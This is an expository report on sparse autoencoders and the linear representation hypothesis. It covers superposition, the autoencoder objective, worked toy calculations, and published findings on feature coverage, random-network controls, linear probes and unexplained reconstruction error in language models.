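# Sparse autoencoders as a wager on the linear representation hypothesis

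## What a sparse autoencoder assumes about a network

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that state as a sum of a few items from a very long learned list. Researchers hope that each item matches one thing the larger network represents, such as that the text is in Arabic or that the current noun is plural. By 2024 the method and its variants dominated mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. But the method can recover a network's concepts only if the network stores them roughly as a sum of this kind, and researchers still dispute how far networks do so.

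A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called the activation. This list can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. When each number is the output of a single neuron, the neurons are the axes of that space.

A single neuron in a real network can respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Activations would be easier to read if each neuron responded to only one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes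 this ideal with an image classifier in which each neuron fires for one visual feature, such as the colour red.

Neurons can be polysemantic for several reasons. The most mundane is that the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Suppose a network stores two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Every neuron then responds to both features, even though the network has enough dimensions for both and a rotation would separate them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to show that polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

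Training can also favour neurons that respond to several features because they lower the loss. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts the token correctly when A is present and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

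The remaining explanation is that the network has more features than neurons, so features have to share neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate them.

### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, and that an activation is a sum of vectors in these directions, each scaled by the strength of its concept. If a text is strongly French and slightly formal, its activation would contain a long vector in the French direction plus a short one in the formal direction. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents.

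A space of *m* dimensions has at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more features than that must let some of their directions overlap, so a readout along one direction also picks up a little of the others. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. The trained networks represented only the two most important features when features were nearly always present, and more when features were rare, up to all five arranged as a pentagon.

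Overlapping features interfere with each other mostly when they occur together, so overlap does less harm when features are rare. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. The readout uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, this readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each. It errs only when both are present and cancel out. A purely linear readout recovers at most half of the variance, however rare the features are.

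### Three versions of the claim

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024), a post written in a personal capacity by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim that networks represent things linearly. The weak form holds that "some or many" of the features that networks use are directions, and the strong form holds that "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith regarded the weak form as well supported, since researchers keep finding directions that they can read or manipulate with predictable results. These successes are weak evidence for the strong form, because nobody was counting the things that failed to show up as directions.

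Smith's main argument against the strong form concerns knowledge contained in a procedure. Suppose a chess program picks move A over move B because a search two hundred moves deep scored A higher. The program in some sense represents A as better, but it may have no internal variable that holds the reasons, only the search itself. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this tacit representation, and no list of directions would contain it. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that a better title would have said the hypothesis *is* wrong.

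The post also separates both forms from an assumption often made alongside them, that each direction has a meaning a human can state on its own. A counter in an internal loop could be a valid direction and still make no sense to someone looking only at input texts.

Both of Smith's forms are about single directions, but the third version doesn't require them. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linear behaviour requires only that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity corresponds to scaling, so a single feature may span several dimensions, as when a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle. Olah thought linear behaviour was much more fundamental. In his view, most interpretability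 work would carry over with small changes if some features turned out to be multidimensional, but it would be "back to the drawing board" if addition and scaling failed. That may well be right for the field as a whole, but it is less reassuring for sparse autoencoders, whose units are single directions by construction.

Some definitions add further conditions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) requires that feature directions be nearly perpendicular and that each activation use only a few of them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, require neither. Their definition has two parts, linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors) and linear accessibility (the activation's dot product with a feature's fixed probe vector gives that feature's strength). They prove that feature vectors can be highly correlated with one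 another and still readable, provided each is nearly perpendicular to the *probes* for the other features. Finding two features that share most of their direction would therefore refute the hypothesis as *From Flat to Hierarchical* defines it, but not as Garg and colleagues define it.

### The autoencoder

The decomposition that Bricken and colleagues use is the hypothesis written as an equation:

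$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a fixed offset (the bias), each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present. Each unit of the trained autoencoder has its own direction and is called a latent. The full list of directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. This report uses "latent" and "feature" as separate terms because whether a given latent matches a feature of the network is the question at issue.

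The encoder computes the strengths in one step:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

The encoder takes a dot product with a learned vector $w_i$, adds a learned constant $c_i$, and sets negative results to zero. The decoder is the weighted sum above, which is linear. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) points out that the linear decoder presupposes linear representation, and that a width greater than the number of dimensions presupposes superposition.

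Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

over a very large number of activations (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues). The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the activation minus its rebuilt version. The second is a sparsity penalty with weight $\lambda$. Nobody supplies labels, and nothing in the loss refers to what the larger network goes on to do with the activation.

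The L1 penalty shown here grows with the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. TopK autoencoders keep the *k* largest encoder outputs on each input and set the rest to zero, so they need no such penalty. JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent its own learned threshold, below which it outputs zero, and penalise the number of active latents. The average of that number over inputs is L0, the usual measure of sparsity.

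Without some pressure of this kind, the problem would have no single answer, because with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many lists of strengths add up to the same activation. For example, three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths changes nothing. Strengths of 0.9, 0 and 0 give the same activation as 1.9, 1 and 1. Of all the lists that give this activation, only the first has a single nonzero strength, so it is the best guess if features really are rare.

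Compressed sensing theory guarantees that if at most *k* out of *m* possible features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough to store them so that a search for the sparsest explanation recovers every strength exactly. That search takes a lot of computation, and a sparse autoencoder doesn't perform it. Its encoder computes only one dot product and applies one threshold for each latent. Garg and colleagues show that linear readouts need a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of *k*, and that adding a bias and a nonlinearity to the readout does not help much. Bricken and colleagues chose the weak encoder on purpose, because a stronger one might find features that the network can't use, since the network can't run such a search either.

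### A failure on perfectly linear data

The same three directions show the weak encoder's limits. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly the right directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, and the encoder takes the ReLU of the input's dot product with each, with no biases. The dot product of any two different directions is −½.

Suppose only the first feature is active, at strength 0.9. The three dot products are 0.9, −0.45 and −0.45. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder returns $0.9\,d_1$, which matches the input exactly.

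Now suppose the first and second features are both active at 0.9. The dot product with $d_1$ is 0.9 from the first feature minus 0.45 from the second, which leaves 0.45. The dot product with $d_2$ is also 0.45. The dot product with $d_3$ is −0.9, which becomes zero. The decoder therefore returns $0.45\,d_1 + 0.45\,d_2$, which has the correct direction but half the correct length. The activation has squared length 0.81 and the error has squared length 0.2025, so 25% of the activation's squared length is unexplained.

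The encoder fails here even though the data are exactly linear, the features are one-dimensional, and the dictionary is perfect. A search for the smallest non-negative strengths would have returned 0.9 and 0.9. Retuning the encoder to recover this pair, while still recovering single features exactly, only shifts the error to other pairs. If all three features are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder could distinguish it from an input with no active features.

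How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has two or more. If each is active on 10%, the proportion is about one in ten. An L1 penalty adds a further error, even when only one feature is active. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, a feature whose true strength is 0.9 has the lowest loss at 0.8.

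### The wager

Shi and colleagues write that sparse dictionaries target "linear, one-dimensional, layer-local features, with sufficient sparsity and identifiability". This description contains five assumptions, and the way the dictionaries are trained adds a sixth.

1. Linear format. Activations are sums of feature contributions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites a counterexample from a simple copying task, where a network learned "onion-like" representations that no linear readout can access.
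2. One-dimensional units. Each feature is one direction with one strength.
3. Features held within one layer. A dictionary trained at one layer describes only what is present there. Shi and colleagues cite work that found directions drifting from layer to layer, which fits features that form gradually, though it also fits features that form early and then grow.
4. Sparse use. Only a few features are active on any one input. How few is few enough depends on the method. In the cases that Cui and colleagues (2025) solved exactly, according to the survey, even the best possible autoencoder recovered the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions.
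5. A unique answer. Smith's post has a good example of how this can fail. Imagine a network that represents coloured shapes with three colour directions and three shape directions. A wide autoencoder can instead learn nine latents, one for each combination. The reconstruction is just as good, and a red square now takes one latent where it used to take two. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, the L1 cost falls as well, from 2 to about 1.41. The sparsity penalty prefers the wrong dictionary.
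6. Training that finds the answer. In an early toy experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, autoencoders recovered known directions, but only with the penalty weight in a "Goldilocks zone". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an autoencoder trained at too low an L0 mixes correlated features together.

Shi and colleagues also report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that comes close to isolating the training assumption. The experiment generated synthetic activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents. JumpReLU and a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. Plain TopK, with features firing at the same constant rate,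 recovered 99.9% of them. This shows that the directions were recoverable, so the other methods missed them for reasons unrelated to linearity.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer in 2023 and on larger models the following year, using dictionaries with tens of millions of latents. They were betting that all six assumptions hold well enough at once. Not every use requires the strong form of the hypothesis, and Smith thought the weak form plus superposition was probably enough for a useful tool. The more ambitious plan of listing every feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous requires the strong form, because the list would miss anything not stored as a direction.

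When a trained dictionary falls short, the shortfall alone doesn't show which assumption failed. An unexplained quarter of the activation could come from a curved feature, from information in no linear format, or from an encoder that halves pairs of ordinary directions. The strong form predicts that a wide enough, well-tuned autoencoder should settle on the true list of features, perhaps with a visible change in the curves as the width grows. Smith, in the discussion under the post, knew of no sign of this even in toy models. But an autoencoder could fail to settle even if the network had a true list, because with a penalty that favours nine coloured shapes over six simple directions, it would keep finding new combinations as long as it had unused latents.

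## What dictionaries trained on language models recovered

In the autumn of 2023, two groups reported that sparse autoencoders trained on language models learn latents that people can interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

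Thousands of latents are too many to read by hand, so they were scored automatically. GPT-4 writes a description of each latent from text on which the latent fires. A language model then uses only the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on other text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, a description of words beginning with W scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

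On average, the latents scored far higher than the coordinate axes, random directions, and the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). Their lead shrank with depth, and by layer 4 they did only about as well as ICA. In the final layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues thought that autoencoders might work less well there, or that late latents are harder to describe from input text because they mostly concern the output.

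They also tested whether the latents affect what the model does. In a sentence like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, recorded the latents, and copied some of the recorded values into a run on the original sentence. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing latents brought the predictions as close to those for the Vanessa sentence as editing PCA components did, with fewer and smaller edits. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage over PCA. The sparsest dictionaries couldn't bring the predictions as close, however many latents they edited, because they rebuilt less of the activation.

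Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and focused most of their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one of these latents is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron most correlated with this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

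One team member rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. When the reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, or 94.5% with 131,072 latents.

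Bricken and colleagues then trained a second model from a different random start and looked for the closest match to each latent. The median correlation was 0.72 between matched latents and 0.46 between matched neurons. They asked whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and took "an agnostic position", though they thought the matches suggested that features have some existence beyond individual models. This evidence is weakened by the fact that both models learned from the same text and could have inherited the same structure from it. The team also pointed out that features in a one-layer model act on the output almost linearly, which makes the linear representation hypothesis more likely to hold there than in a deeper model.

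### Thirty-four million latents

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They named the linear representation and superposition hypotheses as the basis of their approach. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents in the wider dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

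| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The best-known latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held this latent at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

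Another latent fires on mistakes in computer code, such as misspelled variable names or division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. When the team turned it up on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they turned it far down on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the fault. I find this more convincing than the bridge example, because steering works in both directions and its effect is specific.

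This steering is good evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis, that networks use some directions as features. But it uses strengths well outside the normal range, and Templeton and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to interpret. They also tried removing latents that were active at ordinary strengths. Asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model answers Sacramento, and the five latents whose removal weakened that answer most concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most strongly active on the prompt, so anyone who looked only at the strongest latents would have missed it. Templeton and colleagues called this example somewhat cherry-picked.

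Coverage was much weaker. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Using chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the team found that a concept has about an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the training text is close to one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents for the same chance.

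The compute for training an autoencoder grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. If each concept has to appear some fixed number of times in training, the steps must grow in proportion to the latents, so the compute grows with the square of the number of latents. A billion live latents, about 80 times as many as 12 million, would take around 7,000 times the compute, assuming the share of dead latents stays the same. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding every feature would take more compute than training the model had.

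A dictionary can represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify with one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. The network itself may store some boroughs in a similar way, with no separate feature for each.

A missing latent is also weak evidence against linearity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a second version of their synthetic experiment with 3,200 known directions, some active on one input in 16 and others on one in 300,000. The four types of autoencoder they tested each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.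 The rare features were present in the data as directions, so the autoencoders missed them, again, only because of how they were trained.

### Readable latents from random networks

Researchers who infer from readable latents that a network is built of features need an untrained network as a control. If the untrained network yields equally readable latents, readability can't be evidence of what the trained network has learned.

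In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe the latents. To score each description, they gave it to a language model with passages in which some tokens were marked, and asked whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector.

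Heap and colleagues think that the structure may come from the text. Most words and topics are rare, so the input to the network may already be a sparse sum $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly zero strengths and the columns of $D$ are directions. If a layer multiplies this by a random matrix $W$, the result is $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same strengths but new directions. An autoencoder can recover these strengths, and its latents will be readable even though $W$ was never trained. In toy experiments, small random networks with nonlinear layers seemed to make their inputs sparser. A sparse linear description can therefore fit a network's activations well without the network having learned to represent anything that way, which is awkward for the wager.

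Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 and drawn a more reassuring conclusion. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" or a full stop, plus others they couldn't interpret. The two results are compatible, because Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models. They found that latents from random networks respond mostly to one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents from trained networks respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The automated score doesn't reflect this difference well, because a latent that fires on a single word is the easiest kind to describe.

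Results from random networks therefore explain why simple latents are readable, but not why a latent that activates on errors in several programming languages is readable. They also don't explain why steering with a latent has effects that match its description. Bricken and colleagues argued that this match must come from the model, because the autoencoder is trained without any information about what later parts of the model do with an activation.

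### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary instead. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with three restricted versions. One fixed the decoder directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder directions. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

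The soft-frozen dictionaries came close to the ordinary ones on every measure. They explained 79% of the variance versus 85%, scored 0.88 versus 0.90 on automated interpretability, and did as well or better at editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan while leaving its language French. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard tests can't show that features are meaningful. I think the soft-frozen version is a weaker control than its name suggests, because its directions can still learn a lot. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can therefore still reach about 0.6 with almost any target.

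The fully frozen versions are stricter and did clearly worse on some tests. With random decoder directions, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variance, and its score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. With random encoder directions, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. These gaps are the best evidence in the study that ordinary training finds something.

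Random directions had their best result on the test that picks the single latent that best predicts a property, such as the sentiment of a text. With frozen decoder directions, accuracy was 0.70, the same as with ordinary training. This is less surprising because the prediction uses the latents' strengths, which come from an encoder that was free to learn. But even with frozen encoder directions, accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands a few will track any given concept by chance.

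These results seem to conflict with those of Cunningham and colleagues, whose latents easily beat random directions. Sparsity probably explains the difference. Cunningham and colleagues only set negative values to zero, so a random direction was active on roughly half of all inputs, and no short description fits half of all text. In the later study, an average latent was active on about 0.2% of inputs. Latents may be readable largely because they are rarely active.

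The scoring method also lets overly broad descriptions score well. Half of the test passages activated the latent and the other half were random. If a latent fires on some French sentences but not others for no clear reason, the description "French text" will still score well, because few of the random passages are French.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right to me. Given the controls, readability no longer counts as evidence for the sparse-sum picture, while the evidence from editing and steering is weaker but still counts.

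### Linear probes

A linear probe, a much simpler tool, learns one direction from examples with and without some property. It then classifies each activation by comparing its dot product with that direction to a threshold. If a dictionary lists the network's concepts, a classifier built from a few well-chosen latents should do better than a probe when labelled examples are few or unreliable, because there are far fewer possible classifiers to choose from.

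In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoder latents on 113 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task they picked the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a classifier on those. They then added these classifiers to a set of other methods and, for each task, chose whichever method did best on validation data. With plentiful data, adding the autoencoder classifiers changed the choice on 14 tasks and slightly lowered average performance. It gave no average gain when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When the training data contained wrong labels, the autoencoder classifier did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

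The researchers had also hoped that latents would carry over better to new kinds of text, but the autoencoder classifiers often did worse on eight tasks that tested this. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in altered-language versions. The classifier used eight latents, including one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent for living rooms improved the results a little, so irrelevant latents were part of the problem.

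Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in kinds of user requests that were absent from the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which worked very well and took little compute. Partly as a result, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

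A linear probe can succeed on new examples only if some direction in activation space tracks the property. (Success on the training examples would not show this, since activations in Gemma-2-9B have 3,584 dimensions and a probe can fit almost any labels on the 1,024 or fewer examples it trained on.) So when the probe outperforms the autoencoder, the information was there in linear form and the autoencoder lost it or scattered it over many latents. The autoencoders' poorer results are therefore not evidence against linearity, and their cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the training or in the assumption that the network uses few features at once.

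Researchers disagree about how much this result counts even against autoencoders. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion under DeepMind's post that classifiers built on even a perfect dictionary might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers improve when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a separate question from whether the autoencoders found the right concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that doing slightly worse than ordinary probes would have been fine, but that doing much worse implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept for the network or because the autoencoders were bad.

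Another participant in the discussion with Marks developed the first possibility with an example in which the network has its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that nearly matches the benchmark's labels. A dictionary that captured this concept exactly would score worse than a probe trained on those labels, but would still be the better guide to what the network does. I think this is a fair defence of autoencoders as tools for discovery, but it is hard to test and doesn't help anyone who wants to detect harmful intent. A reader of *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the 113-task study, raised the more practical objection that the study used the same layer for every task, when a concept that takes many latents at that layer might take only a few at another.

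A successful probe also can't show that the activation is a sum with a term for the property, because it tests what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility, not linear representation. Shi and colleagues accordingly place successful probes near the bottom of their scale of evidence and reserve the top for experiments that change a feature and measure the effect on behaviour.

A linear probe can read many properties that a network doesn't store separately. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, so a straight line separates them from the other five days, and a linear probe for "weekend" works perfectly. The same is true of Tuesday to Thursday and every other run of neighbouring days. There are 42 such runs, from single days up to six in a row, and linear probes can read them all from the same two dimensions, even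 though the network has stored only one circle.

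## What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a very wide dictionary fails to reconstruct part of the activation. In Claude 3 Sonnet, dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Researchers call the unexplained part dark matter. If it consists only of features the dictionary had no latents for, it should shrink towards zero as the dictionary gets wider.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found signs that it doesn't. They trained TopK autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the latents in the widest one were dead, so wasted width explains little of the result. The error fell as a power law in the width, but the fit was much better with a constant added:

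$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

Here $n$ is the width, $k$ is the number of active latents, and $L$ is the unexplained share of the variance. With 32 active latents, the fitted first term falls by about 11% each time the width doubles, while the constant is about 0.20. At 16 million latents the formula gives 0.10 plus 0.20, so two thirds of the error would remain however wide the dictionary became. With 128 active latents, the constant is still about 0.18.

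The part of the activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their widest autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

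Gao and colleagues were unsure why there should be a constant at all. They suggested that activations contain some other kind of structure, or plain noise. The constant must stand for error that shrinks too slowly to notice rather than a strict limit because, as they point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild everything with one active latent by having a direction for every possible activation. Noise spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions would behave like this, since doubling the size of a dictionary that uses one latent per input could remove only about 0.14% of the error.

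Shi and colleagues consider the origin of the constant unresolved. Curved features are one possible source. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues found in *The Geometric Wall* (2026) that fitted floors in Gemma 2 vary with the curvature and dimension of the activations. But a sparse autoencoder can approximate a curve more and more closely as latents are added, so curvature alone doesn't establish a floor above zero.

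### Predicting the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the error contains by trying to predict it. They used publicly released dictionaries for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. For each dictionary, they fitted a matrix to predict the autoencoder's error on an activation from the activation itself, using 150,000 activations for fitting and 97,000 others for testing.

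A matrix can predict the reconstruction error well from the activation if the dictionary lacks some features. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. The error then contains that feature at full strength whenever it is active, and a matrix that projects the activation onto the missing direction recovers that part of the error exactly.

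The fitted matrices predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, and predicted less for wider dictionaries, as one would expect if wider dictionaries miss fewer features. Engels and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the squared length of the error, which measures its size but not its direction. This worked much better, explaining between 70% and 95% of the variance. Small and large dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

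They called the part of the error that the matrix failed to predict "nonlinear error". In one middle layer of each Gemma model, nonlinear error made up a roughly constant share of the activation's variance across widths at a fixed L0, but in other layers its share fell somewhat as the width grew. The share also fell as L0 rose. Widening the dictionary therefore seemed to remove only linear error in those middle layers. As width grew, the curve fitted to the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain too.

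Engels and colleagues then tested whether the two parts really differ, using a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for which the two parts were about the same size.

- They trained a new autoencoder on each part. It left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part, and the latents from the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less interpretable. These are small gaps for two things that are supposed to differ in kind.
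- They added each part back to the reconstruction and ran the model on the result, repeating this for several dictionaries at the same layer. Each part repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part isn't noise that the model ignores.
- They kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for good strengths separately on each input. With the same number of active latents, this cut the total error by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.
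- They tried to predict the nonlinear part from dictionaries trained on the previous layer's output and on the components that write to the residual stream. These predicted 4–14% of it.

The third result is the most informative, because the search should have removed any error caused only by a weak encoder.

### What "nonlinear" means here

Nonlinear error is the part of the reconstruction error that no linear map of the activation predicts. Despite the name, it need not mean that the network stores some concepts in a nonlinear way. An autoencoder is itself a nonlinear function, so its errors can be nonlinear even when every activation is a plain sum of feature directions.

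The earlier example of three directions in a plane shows this. The error there is zero when one feature is active and 0.5*x*, half the activation, when two are. Suppose single and paired inputs are equally common, with no feature or pair more common than another. By symmetry, the best linear least-squares prediction of the error multiplies the activation by a single number, 0.25, which is the average of 0 and 0.5.

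| Input | True error | Linear prediction | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0 | 0.25*x* | −0.25*x* |
| Two features | 0.5*x* | 0.25*x* | 0.25*x* |

All the activations have the same length, so the variances are easy to compare. The average squared length of the error is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125 times that of the activation. Subtracting the linear map's prediction reduces this to 0.0625 times. The linear map therefore predicts exactly half of the error variance, and the other half counts as "nonlinear error" even though every feature in this example is a direction and the dictionary is perfect.

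If pairs make up a share *p* of the inputs, the same calculation gives a linear map of *p*/2 and a predicted share of *p*. With one pair in ten inputs, 90% of the error is nonlinear. As pairs get rarer, the error shrinks, but a larger share of it is nonlinear. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B, where dictionaries trained on clinical text left a smaller error than general ones, with a larger nonlinear share. The paper attributes this to the specialised dictionaries having already captured the linear features. That is plausible, but a larger nonlinear share doesn't show that the network stores anything nonlinearly.

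The example isn't a model of Gemma. Its predicted error always points along the activation, as if the autoencoder had merely shrunk everything. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5, so the matrix was doing more than undoing shrinkage. A search for the best strengths would also remove all the error in the example, while gradient pursuit barely reduced the nonlinear part of the error in Gemma.

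Engels and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a larger simulation. They summed about 100 active directions out of 100,000 random ones in 4,000 dimensions, and imitated an autoencoder by leaving some directions out of the sum. The simulation had no nonlinearity or noise, so the method should have given a flat line as they left out more directions. Instead it gave a parabola, with the most unexplained variance in the middle. This is probably because the directions overlap, so a matrix that reads the missing features also picks up some of the features that are present.

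Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that, for a million concepts with 100 active at once, a search for sparse strengths needs around 920 dimensions, while a linear readout needs around 20,000. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, which is enough for the search but not for the readout. Engels and colleagues answer that random directions don't represent real ones well, and their method did work on artificial activations built from a trained dictionary's latents. But those latents may not be representative either, if their directions overlap less than the network's features do.

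"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" suggests that the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error is mostly "introduced error", mistakes the autoencoder makes about features it has already learned. This explanation doesn't require the model to store anything nonlinearly. The paper also warns that if part of the error is always a nonlinear function of linear features, a wider dictionary may never learn it.

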